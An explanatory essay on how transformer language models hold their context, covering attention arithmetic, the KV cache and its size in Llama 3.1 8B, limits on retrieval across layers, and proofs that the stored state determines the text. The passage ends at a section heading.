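# Whether a transformer's context is stored text or a stored encoding, and what follows for recall and attention

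## How a transformer holds its context while it runs

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, appends it and repeats. The text it works from at each step is its context, which consists of the user's question, any documents that came with it, and the output so far. Almost all widely used models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Most of these are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers both processes the context and produces the continuation.

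A transformer converts each piece of text in its context into lists of numbers, keeps some of those numbers instead of the text, and uses them while it produces output. People now give these models contracts and whole code bases and expect exact quotations, so it matters what the numbers preserve and how the model retrieves it. A transformer's closest equivalent to looking back at the page is an operation called attention.

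### From text to hidden states

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed list. A typical tokenizer would turn the sentence *The bank flooded in March.* into six integers, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. The network receives only these integers, not the letters.

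Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example of what happens next because Meta published its dimensions, which the makers of the strongest closed models mostly don't do. It has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training sets, and is small and old by the standards of late 2026. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average.

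The network first looks up each token in a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, with 4,096 numbers in each row. The row for *bank* is that token's embedding. It is the same whether the sentence concerns a river or a lender, because the network has not yet used the neighbouring words.

Thirty-two layers follow. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs another, also 4,096 numbers long. Attention first brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from. A position's hidden state at a given layer is the vector it holds after that layer. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of models that exchange internal states instead of text, distinguishes an embedding, which contains no information about the surrounding text, from a hidden state,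 which includes the effect of attention over that text.

The six tokens thus yield six embeddings and then six hidden states per layer, 192 in all. To predict the next token, the network converts the last position's hidden state after the last layer into 128,000 scores, one for each token that could come next.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head, one unit within a layer, multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the information the position needs, the key is what other positions' queries are matched against, and the value is the information the position passes on when matched. The matrices do not change after training, so the same hidden state always gives the same three vectors.

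Write qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ for the vectors at position i, and d for their length, which is 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. To score position j on behalf of position i, the head takes the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The head divides each score by √d, which keeps the scores in a moderate range, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights then determine a mixture of values:

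αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both sums run over positions 1 to i, and oᵢ is the head's output at position i. If the queries, keys and values of all positions are stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the same computation can be written as softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with an added term for the causal mask. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) and most other papers use this compact form.

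Suppose that for the query at *flooded* the scaled scores are 0 for *The*, 2 for *bank* and 0 for *flooded* itself. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The head returns a vector that is mostly the value at *bank*, with a little of the other two.

Llama 3.1 8B runs 32 heads in parallel in every layer, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. Each head has its own queries, but the heads share keys and values in groups of four, so a layer has only 8 sets of keys and values. This is grouped-query attention, which Meta adopted partly to reduce the number of keys and values the model has to store.

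The formulas ignore word order, so swapping the keys and values of two earlier positions leaves the output unchanged. Llama 3 and many other current models supply position through rotary encoding, or RoPE, which *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a position-dependent rotation of queries and keys. The head treats the 128 numbers of a key as 64 pairs, each a point in a plane. At position t it rotates each pair by an angle θt, with a different θ for each pair, and it does the same to queries. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the score between a query at position t and a key at position s depends on the content of both and on the distance t − s. With Llama 3's base setting of 500,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by a few millionths of a radian, so some pairs respond to a shift of a single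 token and others only to long distances. The head does not rotate the values.

### The causal mask

A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which is why the sums above stop at i. In practice, the software computes the whole grid of scores and adds a second grid, the causal mask, with zeros where j ≤ i and minus infinity everywhere else. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. The rule exists because the model learns by predicting each next token of its training text, which would be pointless if later positions already supplied that token.

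In the example, the hidden states at *bank* depend only on *The* and *bank*, at every layer. The first layer's output at *bank* uses only the first two embeddings, and each later layer's output there uses only what the previous layer produced at those two positions. Nothing at *bank* changes when *flooded in March* arrives. If the later words settle which kind of bank the sentence concerns, the network can register that only at the later positions. *Caching*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, says of any token the network has processed that "its representation never changes with respect to future tokens".

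### Prefill and decoding

Because earlier vectors never change, a program can compute them once and keep them. Running a model therefore has two stages. In prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass and produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the remaining output one token at a time.

Suppose the prompt is *The bank flooded in March. When did the bank flood?* and prefill yields *In* as the first word of the reply. To find the next word, the network has to compute the attention output at the position of *In*. By the formula for oᵢ, this requires the query at that position and the keys and values of every position so far. Earlier queries are not needed, and earlier hidden states matter only through the keys and values already computed from them. The software therefore keeps the keys and values of all past tokens, at all layers, in a store called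 the KV cache and discards the rest.

| What the network computes for one token in Llama 3.1 8B | Size | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,096 numbers | discarded |
| Hidden state | 4,096 numbers per layer | discarded |
| Queries | 32 × 128 numbers per layer | discarded |
| Attention weights | one per head for each position so far, in every layer | discarded |
| Keys | 8 × 128 numbers per layer | kept |
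| Values | 8 × 128 numbers per layer | kept |

One layer's keys and values total 2,048 numbers per token, half as many as the hidden state they are computed from. The cache holds nothing computed from the top layer's output at past positions, because no later layer turns that output into keys and values.

Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes explanatory material on language models, illustrates the process with the prompt "Time flies". Once the model has selected "fast", the next call can take just that token and the cache as input. Every layer computes a query, a key and a value for "fast", compares the query with the stored keys and the new key, and adds the new key and value to the cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process all three words again in every layer, and the repeated work would grow with each new token.

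Even with the cache, each new query must be compared with every retained key, as Raschka notes. A decoding step does little arithmetic but reads the whole cache from memory, so Tarasov and colleagues describe decoding as commonly limited by memory speed and prefill as commonly limited by computing power.

In exact arithmetic, a model with a cache and a model that recomputes everything give identical results. Real hardware rounds, so (a + b) + c does not always give the same result as a + (b + c). *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that in 16-bit arithmetic the two methods drift apart because they add the same numbers in different orders. The drift was systematic and large enough to change which tokens came out. The paper used a control run in 32-bit arithmetic to trace the drift to rounding order, so it comes from the number format, and both methods still carry out the same mathematics.

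Models can keep their context as vectors in several forms, not only as a full set of keys and values. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) saved hidden states and rebuilt the keys and values from them by matrix multiplication. For a single token, this took about 1.1 times as long as reading saved keys and values from memory. From 50 tokens upwards it was faster in all five models tested, and at 500 tokens the largest model needed 0.17 times as long. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, saving a hidden state for every layer would take twice the space of saving the keys and values. Some models use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and layer and reconstructs each head's keys and values from it. Sliding-window layers keep only the keys and values of recent tokens, so their cache stops growing, as Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains. Mamba models have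 no keys and values and carry a state of fixed size instead.

### How large the store is

The size of the cache follows from the dimensions. A token leaves one key and one value in each set, in each layer, so its cost in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. The model's own page, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, confirms the grouped-query attention and a context of 128k tokens, and its sample code loads the model in bfloat16, a format with two bytes per number. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a version derived from the same model lists the rest: 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and room for 131,072 positions. That gives

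2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

An average English token is about four bytes of text, so the cache is some 33,000 times as large as the text it encodes. The 26-character sentence *The bank flooded in March.* takes up 786,432 bytes in the cache. A full context window holds about half a megabyte of English, and its cache takes up 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's parameters would in the same format.

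The network computes every number in the cache from the tokens and its own parameters, so the cache cannot contain anything about a document that the document does not contain. The cache is large because it stores 512 vectors for each token, two for each of 8 heads in each of 32 layers, and each vector comes from a different stage or kind of processing. This size does not guarantee that every distinction in the text survives. Even a very large encoding can encode two different inputs identically, and whether a transformer's does so needs a separate argument.

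Keeping the cache is plainly worth the space for companies that run models. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) compares the time to recompute a 128k-token cache on a current Nvidia chip with the time to fetch it over a data link. The cache is 41.9 gigabytes, which is what the same calculation gives for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model with its 80 layers. Fetching is 38 times faster on the slowest route the paper considers and 2,100 times faster on the fastest. These times are calculated, not measured on a live service, but the gap is so large that measurements would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

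### Where the text remains

The application, the ordinary software around the network, keeps the text after prefill ends. Hugging Face's *Caching* includes a short generation program that shows this. The program keeps a growing list of all the token numbers, from both prompt and output, and uses it at the end to print the reply. At each step after prefill, it passes only the newest token number and the cache to the network.

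Commercial services also keep the encoding separate from the text. OpenAI tells developers that its prompt cache, which carries the stored state from one request to the next, "stores key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves". A later request can reuse that state only if it begins with exactly the same tokens, so the application has to send the text again for the service to check. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar scheme. For customers whose prompts the company does not retain, it holds the KV cache in memory along with cryptographic hashes. These are short codes computed from data, and they allow a comparison without the original. In one sample request, a user gives a name and a line of work and later asks what that work was. The application sends the whole exchange, including the earlier answer, and the service matches as much of it as it can against the cache.

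If nothing matches, because the entry has expired or the application has changed an early word, the service runs prefill again from the text. The network can therefore always re-encode the text, but only between calls, when the surrounding software starts the process. While the network is producing an answer, each step works only from the newest token and the stored vectors of the tokens before it.

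People disagree about whether this amounts to rereading. On one view, the KV cache only saves time. If the application passed the whole text through the network again, the network would compute the same keys and values, rounding aside, so consulting the stored ones is as good as going back to the text and much faster. OpenAI's guide leans this way when it describes the stored states as what allows the model to refer back to earlier tokens. On the other view, the stored state is a memory with its own limits. The network computed each token's vectors without using any later tokens, which often include the question. It can reach those vectors only by comparing queries with keys, and it gets back a weighted mixture of values rather than the words themselves. Both sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether a sentence in the context is as available to the model as a sentence on an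 open page is to a reader, or whether a model can hold a passage in full and still misquote it or fail to find it.

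## What the architecture alone implies about looking things up

The attention formulas settle part of this disagreement without experiments. They determine when the network encodes a word, which later steps can use the result, and how a lookup divides its weight among the stored entries. These facts hold for every standard decoder-only transformer, and training can soften their effects but not remove them.

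### Encoding comes before the question

Suppose a prompt consists of a forty-page lease followed by the question *Who pays if the boiler breaks?* The keys and values at the boiler clause are computed from that clause and the pages before it, so the question doesn't affect them. Pakniyat (2026), in a paper that describes language models in terms of control theory, proves this for the whole network by adding one token to a context of n tokens. The table of embeddings gains a row at the bottom, and its first n rows stay the same. Normalisation, which rescales each vector before each step, and the feed-forward network both work on one row at a time. The grid of attention scores gains a row and a column, but the causal mask gives the new token a weight of zero in every earlier row. So if a layer's first n input rows stay the same, its first n output rows do too. Since the first n embeddings stay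 the same, so do the first n rows in every layer above them.

The boiler clause thus has the same vectors whether the user then asks about the boiler, asks about pets or requests a French translation, so one encoding has to serve every possible continuation. When the model mispredicts a word during training, the correction passes back through attention to the matrices that produced the earlier keys and values. Over many texts, this favours matrices that store at each position the information that later positions tend to need. Answering an unusual question may still require information that they do not store.

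For example, a prompt might list a hundred employees and their years of birth, then ask *Which of them were born in a leap year?* An attention head can pick out the right entries directly only if the network worked out at each year, before the prompt mentioned leap years, whether it was a leap year. Otherwise the positions after the question have to fetch the years and test them. A person with the same list would go back through it and check each year.

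If the question comes before the list, the vectors at every year can draw on the question, so the network can check each year as it encodes it. Repeating the whole prompt has a similar effect, because the second copy of the list follows the first copy of the question. Behavioural tests are needed to measure how much either arrangement helps.

### The first layer stores the tokens in code

When the first layer computes its keys and values, no attention has taken place yet, so each position still holds its bare embedding. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, a study of attacks on stored caches, write the value that one head stores for a token t as

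v(t) = W_V N(E[t]) + β_V

Here E[t] is the token's row in the embedding table, N is normalisation, W_V is the head's value matrix and β_V is a constant vector, which Llama models leave out. The formula does not include position because rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys. The two occurrences of *bank* in *The bank flooded in March. When did the bank flood?* therefore have identical first-layer values, and their first-layer keys differ only by a rotation.

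Anyone with the published weights can put all 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B through this formula and keep the results as a dictionary, which would take up about 262 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Looking up a stored value in the dictionary gives its token, provided that no two tokens share a value. Two tokens are unlikely to share one, because the vocabulary supplies only 128,000 vectors and two of them would have to agree in all 1,024 numbers. The formula doesn't strictly rule it out, though, because the layer's value matrices together turn 4,096 numbers into 1,024 and so must send many different vectors to the same result.

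As Yi and colleagues note, the formula does not hold in deeper layers, where a value also depends on the tokens before it. It also does not cover every model that adds position information to the embeddings. GPT-2, the older model that Pakniyat uses as an example, starts each position from the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so its first-layer values depend on both.

In the first layer, a model like Llama stores its context as encoded text, with one code per token. The arrangement of the entries and the rotation of the keys record the order. The network can make only limited use of this text because each first-layer query depends only on its own token. The query at the end of *Who pays if the boiler breaks?* is the same, apart from its rotation, as the query at any other question mark. The first layer therefore stores the wording most directly, but its queries don't yet contain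 anything about what the user asked.

### Each layer reads only its own entries

The same trade-off continues through all the layers. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes a transformer as a computer program with one memory block per layer. The program runs once for each token and must visit the blocks in order. At each block it writes one entry, for its own position, and then reads the entries of all positions up to its own. It has no other access to the memory. A block 80 per cent of the way through holds the results of much more computation than one at 20 per cent, but the program can read the later block only when it has a fifth of its work left.

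At the last position of the boiler question, nineteen layers of Llama 3.1 8B have contributed to the query of a layer-20 head. That query may be quite specific, something like *whoever is liable for repairs to the heating*. The head compares it with the layer-20 keys of the lease and returns a mixture of the layer-20 values. The first-layer entries, with their one code word per token, are in the same memory, but the network has no operation that compares a layer-20 query with them.

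The exact wording of the clause can therefore reach this head only if it is still present in the hidden states from which layer 20 computes its keys and values. It may well be, because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector for *tenant* is now its original embedding plus the results of nineteen layers. That sum is a vector of 4,096 numbers, from which the layer's value matrices compute 1,024. The weights determine whether those 1,024 numbers distinguish *tenant* from *lessee*, or 14 days from 15.

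A head in layer 3 can also copy the wording to the question's own position, where the hidden state can carry it to later layers. But only two layers have processed the question by then, so the head must fetch the wording before the network has worked out in any detail what the question requires.

Questions that need several lookups in a row make the constraint tighter. Suppose the user asks for the phone number of the landlord's insurer, the lease names the landlord on its first page, and an appendix lists insurers by landlord. A head must first bring the landlord's name to the question's position. Only a higher layer can then form a query with that name and match it to the appendix, and the appendix details must still be available at that layer. Each dependent lookup takes at least one layer, so Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, can chain at most 32 of them for a single token. The network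 may save steps if it has already linked the insurer to the landlord while encoding the appendix, which is possible because the first page came earlier.

After the model produces a token, the next position starts again from the first layer. Each layer computes its keys and values before its own attention and feed-forward steps, so a result computed in layer 30 at the previous position first appears in the stored keys and values of layer 31. In a 32-layer model, only the heads in layers 31 and 32 can read it there. The result can reach the first layer of the next position only if the model writes it out as a token. If the model writes *The landlord is Hartley Estates* before it looks for the insurer, every layer can use that result, and the second lookup can begin in the early layers.

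As nostalgebraist explains, the restriction exists because of training. If the first layer could read the sixteenth layer's entries for the previous token, the network would have to finish one token before starting the next. Because each layer needs only the entries that the same layer has just written, the computer can process thousands of positions in parallel, both in training and in prefill. The restriction seems unnecessary during generation, when all the higher layers already have entries for earlier tokens.

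### A lookup with numbers

Within a layer, the softmax formula determines what a query retrieves. Suppose the scaled scores of three stored entries are 6, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 411.8, so the weights are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. The head returns something very close to the value of the best match, so for practical purposes it has retrieved one item.

Suppose the lease sets a notice period of thirty days and an amendment changes it to sixty. The two passages have almost the same wording, and their keys score 6 and 5.8. Ignoring other entries, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the head returns 55 per cent of one value plus 45 per cent of the other. This is a blend of two vectors, not an average of two quantities, so it does not represent a notice period of 43 or 44 days. A later layer may turn it into high scores for both *thirty* and *sixty*, and the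 choice then depends on other evidence or on chance. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and a split of 98 to 2 would need a difference of about 3.9.

Long contexts add a problem of numbers. If one entry scores 6 and 100,000 others score 0, the match has an exponential of 403 against a total of 100,000 for the rest, and its weight is 0.4 per cent. In general, an entry that leads N equal competitors by a margin m gets a weight of

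1 / (1 + N e⁻ᵐ)

which reaches one half when m is the natural logarithm of N. For 100,000 competitors that is about 11.5. Each tenfold increase in the length of the context raises the required margin by 2.3, so the difficulty grows slowly but never stops growing.

Real competitors' scores vary. If they follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the high scorers raise the required margin by 0.5, to about 12. In an idealised case, a query and a key each consist of 128 numbers of typical size 1. If the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, their dot product is 128, and dividing by √128 gives a score of 11.3. Unrelated keys of the same size score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so against 100,000 of them even a perfect match would get only a third of the weight.

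A model need not stay at that scale, however, because training sets the matrices that produce queries and keys, and longer vectors give higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B also has 1,024 attention heads, so it doesn't depend on one comparison. A lower layer can mark a promising region of the text so that keys there stand out to a higher layer. The arithmetic shows only that a match strong enough to retrieve something from a page may be too weak to retrieve it from a book.

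Statisticians call this kind of operation kernel smoothing, which estimates a quantity at one point by averaging the observations around it, with more weight on nearer ones. Cosma Shalizi's notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* credit a 2019 paper with first publishing this connection, and also describe attention as a continuous generalisation of an associative array. An associative array is a programming structure that stores values under keys and either returns the one value stored under the exact key or reports that the key does not exist. An attention head can do neither strictly, because every entry gets some positive weight and the weights add up to one even if nothing in the context resembles the query. If a thousand entries all score 0, the head returns the average of their values, and any sign that the search failed has to come from elsewhere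 in the network.

### Reading a page and consulting the store

A person looking for the boiler clause scans the page, seeing only a few words sharply at a time, and may skip a paragraph or stop before the last page. A head compares its query with every key in one operation, so it doesn't skip entries or stop early, and text from a hundred thousand tokens back takes no more steps to reach than text from the previous line. But a person can check a clause, decide it is the wrong one and keep looking. A head can't do this because it makes all its comparisons at once, and only a head in a higher layer can act on the result.

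Readers can also find text by its location, whatever it says. They may remember that a clause was near the top of a left-hand page, or turn to section 14 because the contents page lists it. Attention relies mainly on resemblance. A query has to match something in a key for the head to return the associated value. Rotary encoding lets scores depend on distance from the current position, so a head can reliably pick out the previous token, but nothing in rotary encoding corresponds to *the forty-first line*. The network can find that line only if it counted lines while encoding the text and stored the count where a query can match it, or if the line is numbered in the text.

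The most important difference for the dispute appears on a second reading. When a person rereads a clause with a new question, they perceive and interpret the same ink again, guided by that question. They may find that a clause that seemed to concern payment also contains an exception for emergencies. When a transformer looks up the clause again, the keys and values are the same as before, and only the query and the later processing of the retrieved mixture change. That can make a large difference, because a new query can draw out parts of a value that an earlier lookup left unused, but it can't recover a distinction that the encoding dropped.

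In another post, nostalgebraist points out that a person needs far longer for a 400-page book than for a street sign, and can use that time to think, ask questions and turn back to check something. A transformer does more arithmetic on a longer input, but the extra arithmetic runs in parallel. It therefore can't support reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as finding a character's earlier appearances and, if there are any, checking what she was carrying. Those steps have to happen in successive layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers whether the prompt is six tokens or 128,000, and whether the question is easy or hard.

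Models get additional steps by writing, since each output token brings another full pass through the layers, with new queries at every layer. Current models often write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. If a model copies out the boiler clause while reasoning, the copy gets new keys and values at positions after the question, so the network can encode the words with the question available. The same happens when an agent reopens a file and the software appends its text to the context. Both are much closer to a person's second reading than an attention lookup is, though the model's own copy can contain errors if the lookups that produced it were inaccurate.

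### Two true premises

Pakniyat's paper confirms that the cache and the newest token are enough to compute the next output and the next cache, and that the output is mathematically identical to that of a fresh pass over the whole text. nostalgebraist likewise points out that running the model word by word and running it in parallel carry out the same computation. People who regard the cache as a faster way of rereading start from this equivalence, and many conclude that only the text persists between steps. Some compare a chat model to a person with no short-term memory who writes down everything anyone says and rereads the notes before each reply.

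One Hacker News commenter argued that it makes no difference whether a model generated a thought or a user typed the same words into the prompt, because the next input would be the same. On this account, hidden computation can carry over from one token to the next only through the tokens themselves. Another commenter, miven, replied that the keys and values also survive, grow with each token and get reused at every later step. Hidden results do carry over, within the limits of the same-layer rule. What layer 30 computed at one token goes into the stored keys and values of layers 31 and 32, which can read it at every later token, but it can reach layers 1 to 30 only as text. The first commenter is still right that the source of the words makes no difference, since typing the same words would have produced the same hidden results.

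Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, give the memory view a formal version. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, is an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a vector, its state, from each step to the next. Each of its layers computes

(output, new state) = f(input, old state)

Oren and colleagues allow the state to be a table with several rows and let the number of rows depend on the step. With one row at all times, the result is an ordinary RNN. With one row per token, and with the keys and values as the contents of the table, it is a decoder-only transformer:

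(output, (Kₜ, Vₜ)) = f(input, (Kₜ₋₁, Vₜ₋₁))

The old and new tables belong to the same layer, which restates the same-layer rule. The likeness to an RNN is limited, because an ordinary RNN overwrites its state at each step, whereas a transformer appends a row and leaves the others unchanged. An RNN must also finish one step before it begins the next, a dependence that the transformer's design removes.

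Oren and colleagues note in a footnote that their argument applies equally to a transformer that runs without a cache. Such a transformer does go back to the words at every step, but it encodes the boiler clause again without reference to the boiler question, gets the same keys and values as before, and compares the question's queries with them. The cache therefore loses nothing that recomputation would keep. This doesn't settle whether recomputation keeps everything that was on the page.

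A transformer encodes its context first and retrieves from it later, so it is fair to call the context a memory. But that does not mean information is lost, and a memory can be as accurate as the original text. The first-layer values are close to an exact code for the tokens, and a lookup can put 98 per cent of its weight on the right entry.

Pakniyat's paper uses both descriptions. Where it treats text generation as a process in time, the state of the system is the string of tokens. Where it looks inside the network, the state is the cache, which it describes as absorbing the history of past inputs into a "minimal sufficient statistic". The proof establishes that the cache is sufficient but not that it is minimal, and the string of token numbers determines the same output in a tiny fraction of the space. Either can serve as the state, so the choice of word settles little. How much of the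 wording survives in the vectors at each layer, and how dependably later queries can retrieve it, remain in dispute. Both depend on the weights, which the formulas don't specify.

The equivalence holds only while the cache contains an entry for every token of the text that the program would recompute. If the software drops the oldest entries to save memory, the remaining entries still contain information drawn from the deleted ones, whereas a fresh pass over the shortened text would produce vectors without that information. The cache then no longer matches a fresh encoding of any text that the application holds.

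Oren and colleagues tested how models fare in this condition. Their method, TOVA, limits the number of entries and, once the store is full, removes the entry with the lowest attention weight at each step. They applied it to models of about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. When predicting the text of books with one eighth of the entries, the models came within 0.4 points of their full performance on perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. When answering questions about research papers, which requires specific details, they needed half of the entries to come within one point of their full score. These models are old and their contexts short by current standards, but the gap between the two tasks fits the derivation. TOVA removes entries based on what the current token attends to, so it can discard a detail that matters only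 for a later question.

They also found that keeping the entry for the first token was important. This makes sense because attention weights always sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere, and a fixed entry at the start is a harmless place for it.

### Results that the text does not state

Unlike a page, a transformer's stored context can also hold inferences that the text doesn't state. Suppose an invoice lists items of 40, 35 and 30 and gives an incorrect total of 115. While encoding the total, the network can compare it with the earlier figures, and if it does, its higher layers may store a sign of the mismatch in the keys and values at that position. A later query could then retrieve that sign directly, whereas a person returning to the page would have to do the sum again.

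*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies such results to scoring partial solutions to mathematics problems. Programs that search for a solution often generate many partial ones and need a second model, a process reward model, to score how promising each one is. The usual scorer encodes the entire text of a solution from scratch. KV-PRM instead reuses the solving model's cache and appends a single question mark. At that position, it runs the same model with a small trained modification and computes the score from the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign. On three sets of mathematics problems, with models of up to eight billion parameters, it matched and often outperformed scorers that re-encode the text, using up to 5,000 times less arithmetic per score.

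The comparison scorer had the same design and training data, but its modification applied at every token, so it could encode the whole solution specifically for judging it. The other scorer used a cache that the unmodified model had produced while writing the solution. The comparison scorer did no better, which suggests that here the cached vectors already contained most of what a judge needed, since a single token has only one pass through the layers and could hardly have checked thousands of tokens of working step by step. The result concerns solutions that language models had generated, on a task close to the one that produced the cache, so it does not show that an encoding would serve an unrelated question equally well.

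Kuang and colleagues go further and argue that the cache has a greater information capacity than the text, but the network computes the cache from the tokens, so a given model can produce at most as many different caches as there are different texts. Their proof assumes that every hidden state is a sum of independent directions of meaning, each of which is present, absent or reversed. A vector of 4,096 numbers could then take 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ different values, equivalent to about 6,500 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17. This counts all the vectors that could exist, including those the network never produces. The paper also states that the best possible judge working from the cache would make no more errors than the best possible judge working from the text. Their error rates would be equal, since a judge with the text and the model's weights could always compute the cache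 first. The cache helped in the experiments because the scorer did not have to repeat that computation.

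## Proofs about how much of the text the stored state keeps

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, the state a transformer computes from a document almost always determines the document's exact text. This holds even though many steps inside the transformer lose information. Normalisation turns a vector and its double into almost the same result, each layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes 1,024 value numbers from 4,096, and an attention head blends many values into one.

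Their theorem concerns the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, which the network turns into scores for the next token. This state is written r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ is the list of all the model's parameters. Suppose θ starts at random values from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and then goes through any finite number of training steps. With probability one, the mapping from prompts to states is injective, meaning that any two different prompts that fit in the context window produce different states.

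The lossy steps don't contradict this, because there are infinitely many vectors but only finitely many prompts. If a thousand points are scattered through a room and each casts a shadow straight down, the shadows lose all information about height, but two of them coincide only if one point is directly above another.

### The proof

Fix two prompts, say a lease with a notice period of *thirty* days and the same lease with *sixty*. Treat the parameters as the variable and define

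h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two final states, which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Embedding and matrix multiplication use only sums and products. The softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero. Normalisation divides by a square root that a small added constant keeps above zero, and the feed-forward networks use smooth functions. Combining analytic functions in these ways gives another analytic function.

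An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points. The function max(0, x) is zero along half the number line, but it has a corner at 0 and so is not analytic. With two variables, the zeros typically form curves in the plane, and a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on one.

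It is therefore enough to find one setting of θ that separates the two prompts, and the resulting model needn't be useful. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues set every layer's parameters to zero, so that the final state is just the last embedding, and give the two tokens different rows in the table. The two leases end in the same words, so separating them requires attention. The construction uses one head in the first layer and switches off everything else. It makes the last position's query match the key at the first place where the prompts differ, and gives that place a nonzero value in one prompt and a zero value in the other. By the lookup arithmetic in the previous section, putting 99 per cent of the weight on one entry against 1,000 others requires a score lead of ln(99 × 1,000), or about 11.5. The head's outputs then differ, and the remaining layers pass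 the difference on. As written, the construction fails when the second prompt's token at that place is also the shared last token, but swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

This argument covers one pair of prompts. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the collision sets of all pairs together still have zero volume, and a random θ avoids all of them with probability 1.

A trained model is no longer random, and training might conceivably steer it into a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error and η the step size. The danger would be a step that flattens a region with volume onto a thin set, as an instruction to set some parameter to zero does. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives shows whether this happens, since it is zero where the step flattens space. It is also analytic in θ, so again a single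 point where it isn't zero will do. At θ = 0 it works out as

(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so the expression is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Each step therefore leaves the parameters with a density, and after any finite number of steps they still avoid the collision sets with probability one. The same holds when each step uses a batch of examples.

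### What the theorem assumes

The conditions on the network are mild. It needs a hidden state of at least four numbers, at least one attention head per layer, and analytic functions in its feed-forward networks. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all meet the last condition.

Collisions can still be built by hand. If *tenant* and *lessee* have the same row in the embedding table, two leases that differ only in that word produce identical vectors at every layer. An engineer could also cause a collision by giving two positions the same position vector and setting the other weights to remove any other information about order. Both cases have zero probability under random initialisation.

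One exception occurs without tampering. The formal model in the proof adds a position vector to each embedding, but Llama does not. Suppose a model like Llama receives a prompt that repeats only the token *the*. Every position has the same first-layer value, and attention weights sum to one, so each head returns that value however it distributes the weights. The feed-forward network then produces the same output at every position, and so does every later layer. The last state is therefore identical after five copies and after five hundred, for every choice of parameters. However, Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the beginning of each text. That marker has a different value, so the mixture of values that attention returns does depend on the number of copies.

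von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, restates the theorem in a form that allows for such cases. At each layer separately, either some pair of prompts collides for all parameters, or the layer is injective for all parameters outside a set of measure zero.

A more serious limitation is that computers don't use real numbers. As von Strauss notes, an actual model's parameters lie on a finite grid, and the guarantee about training does not cover low-precision updates or explicit clipping. The grid has measure zero, so the theorem alone cannot rule out that a given downloaded model gives two different texts the same stored state. It makes such an exact collision unlikely, but doesn't establish how close the states of two different texts can be.

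The theorem is about a single vector, but it extends to the whole KV cache. If two different prompts left identical caches, with room in the window for one more token, then appending the same token to both would produce the same next hidden state, because that state depends only on the cache and the new token. The theorem rules this out, since the two longer prompts are still different. In exact arithmetic, the cache therefore determines the text.

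### States that come arbitrarily close

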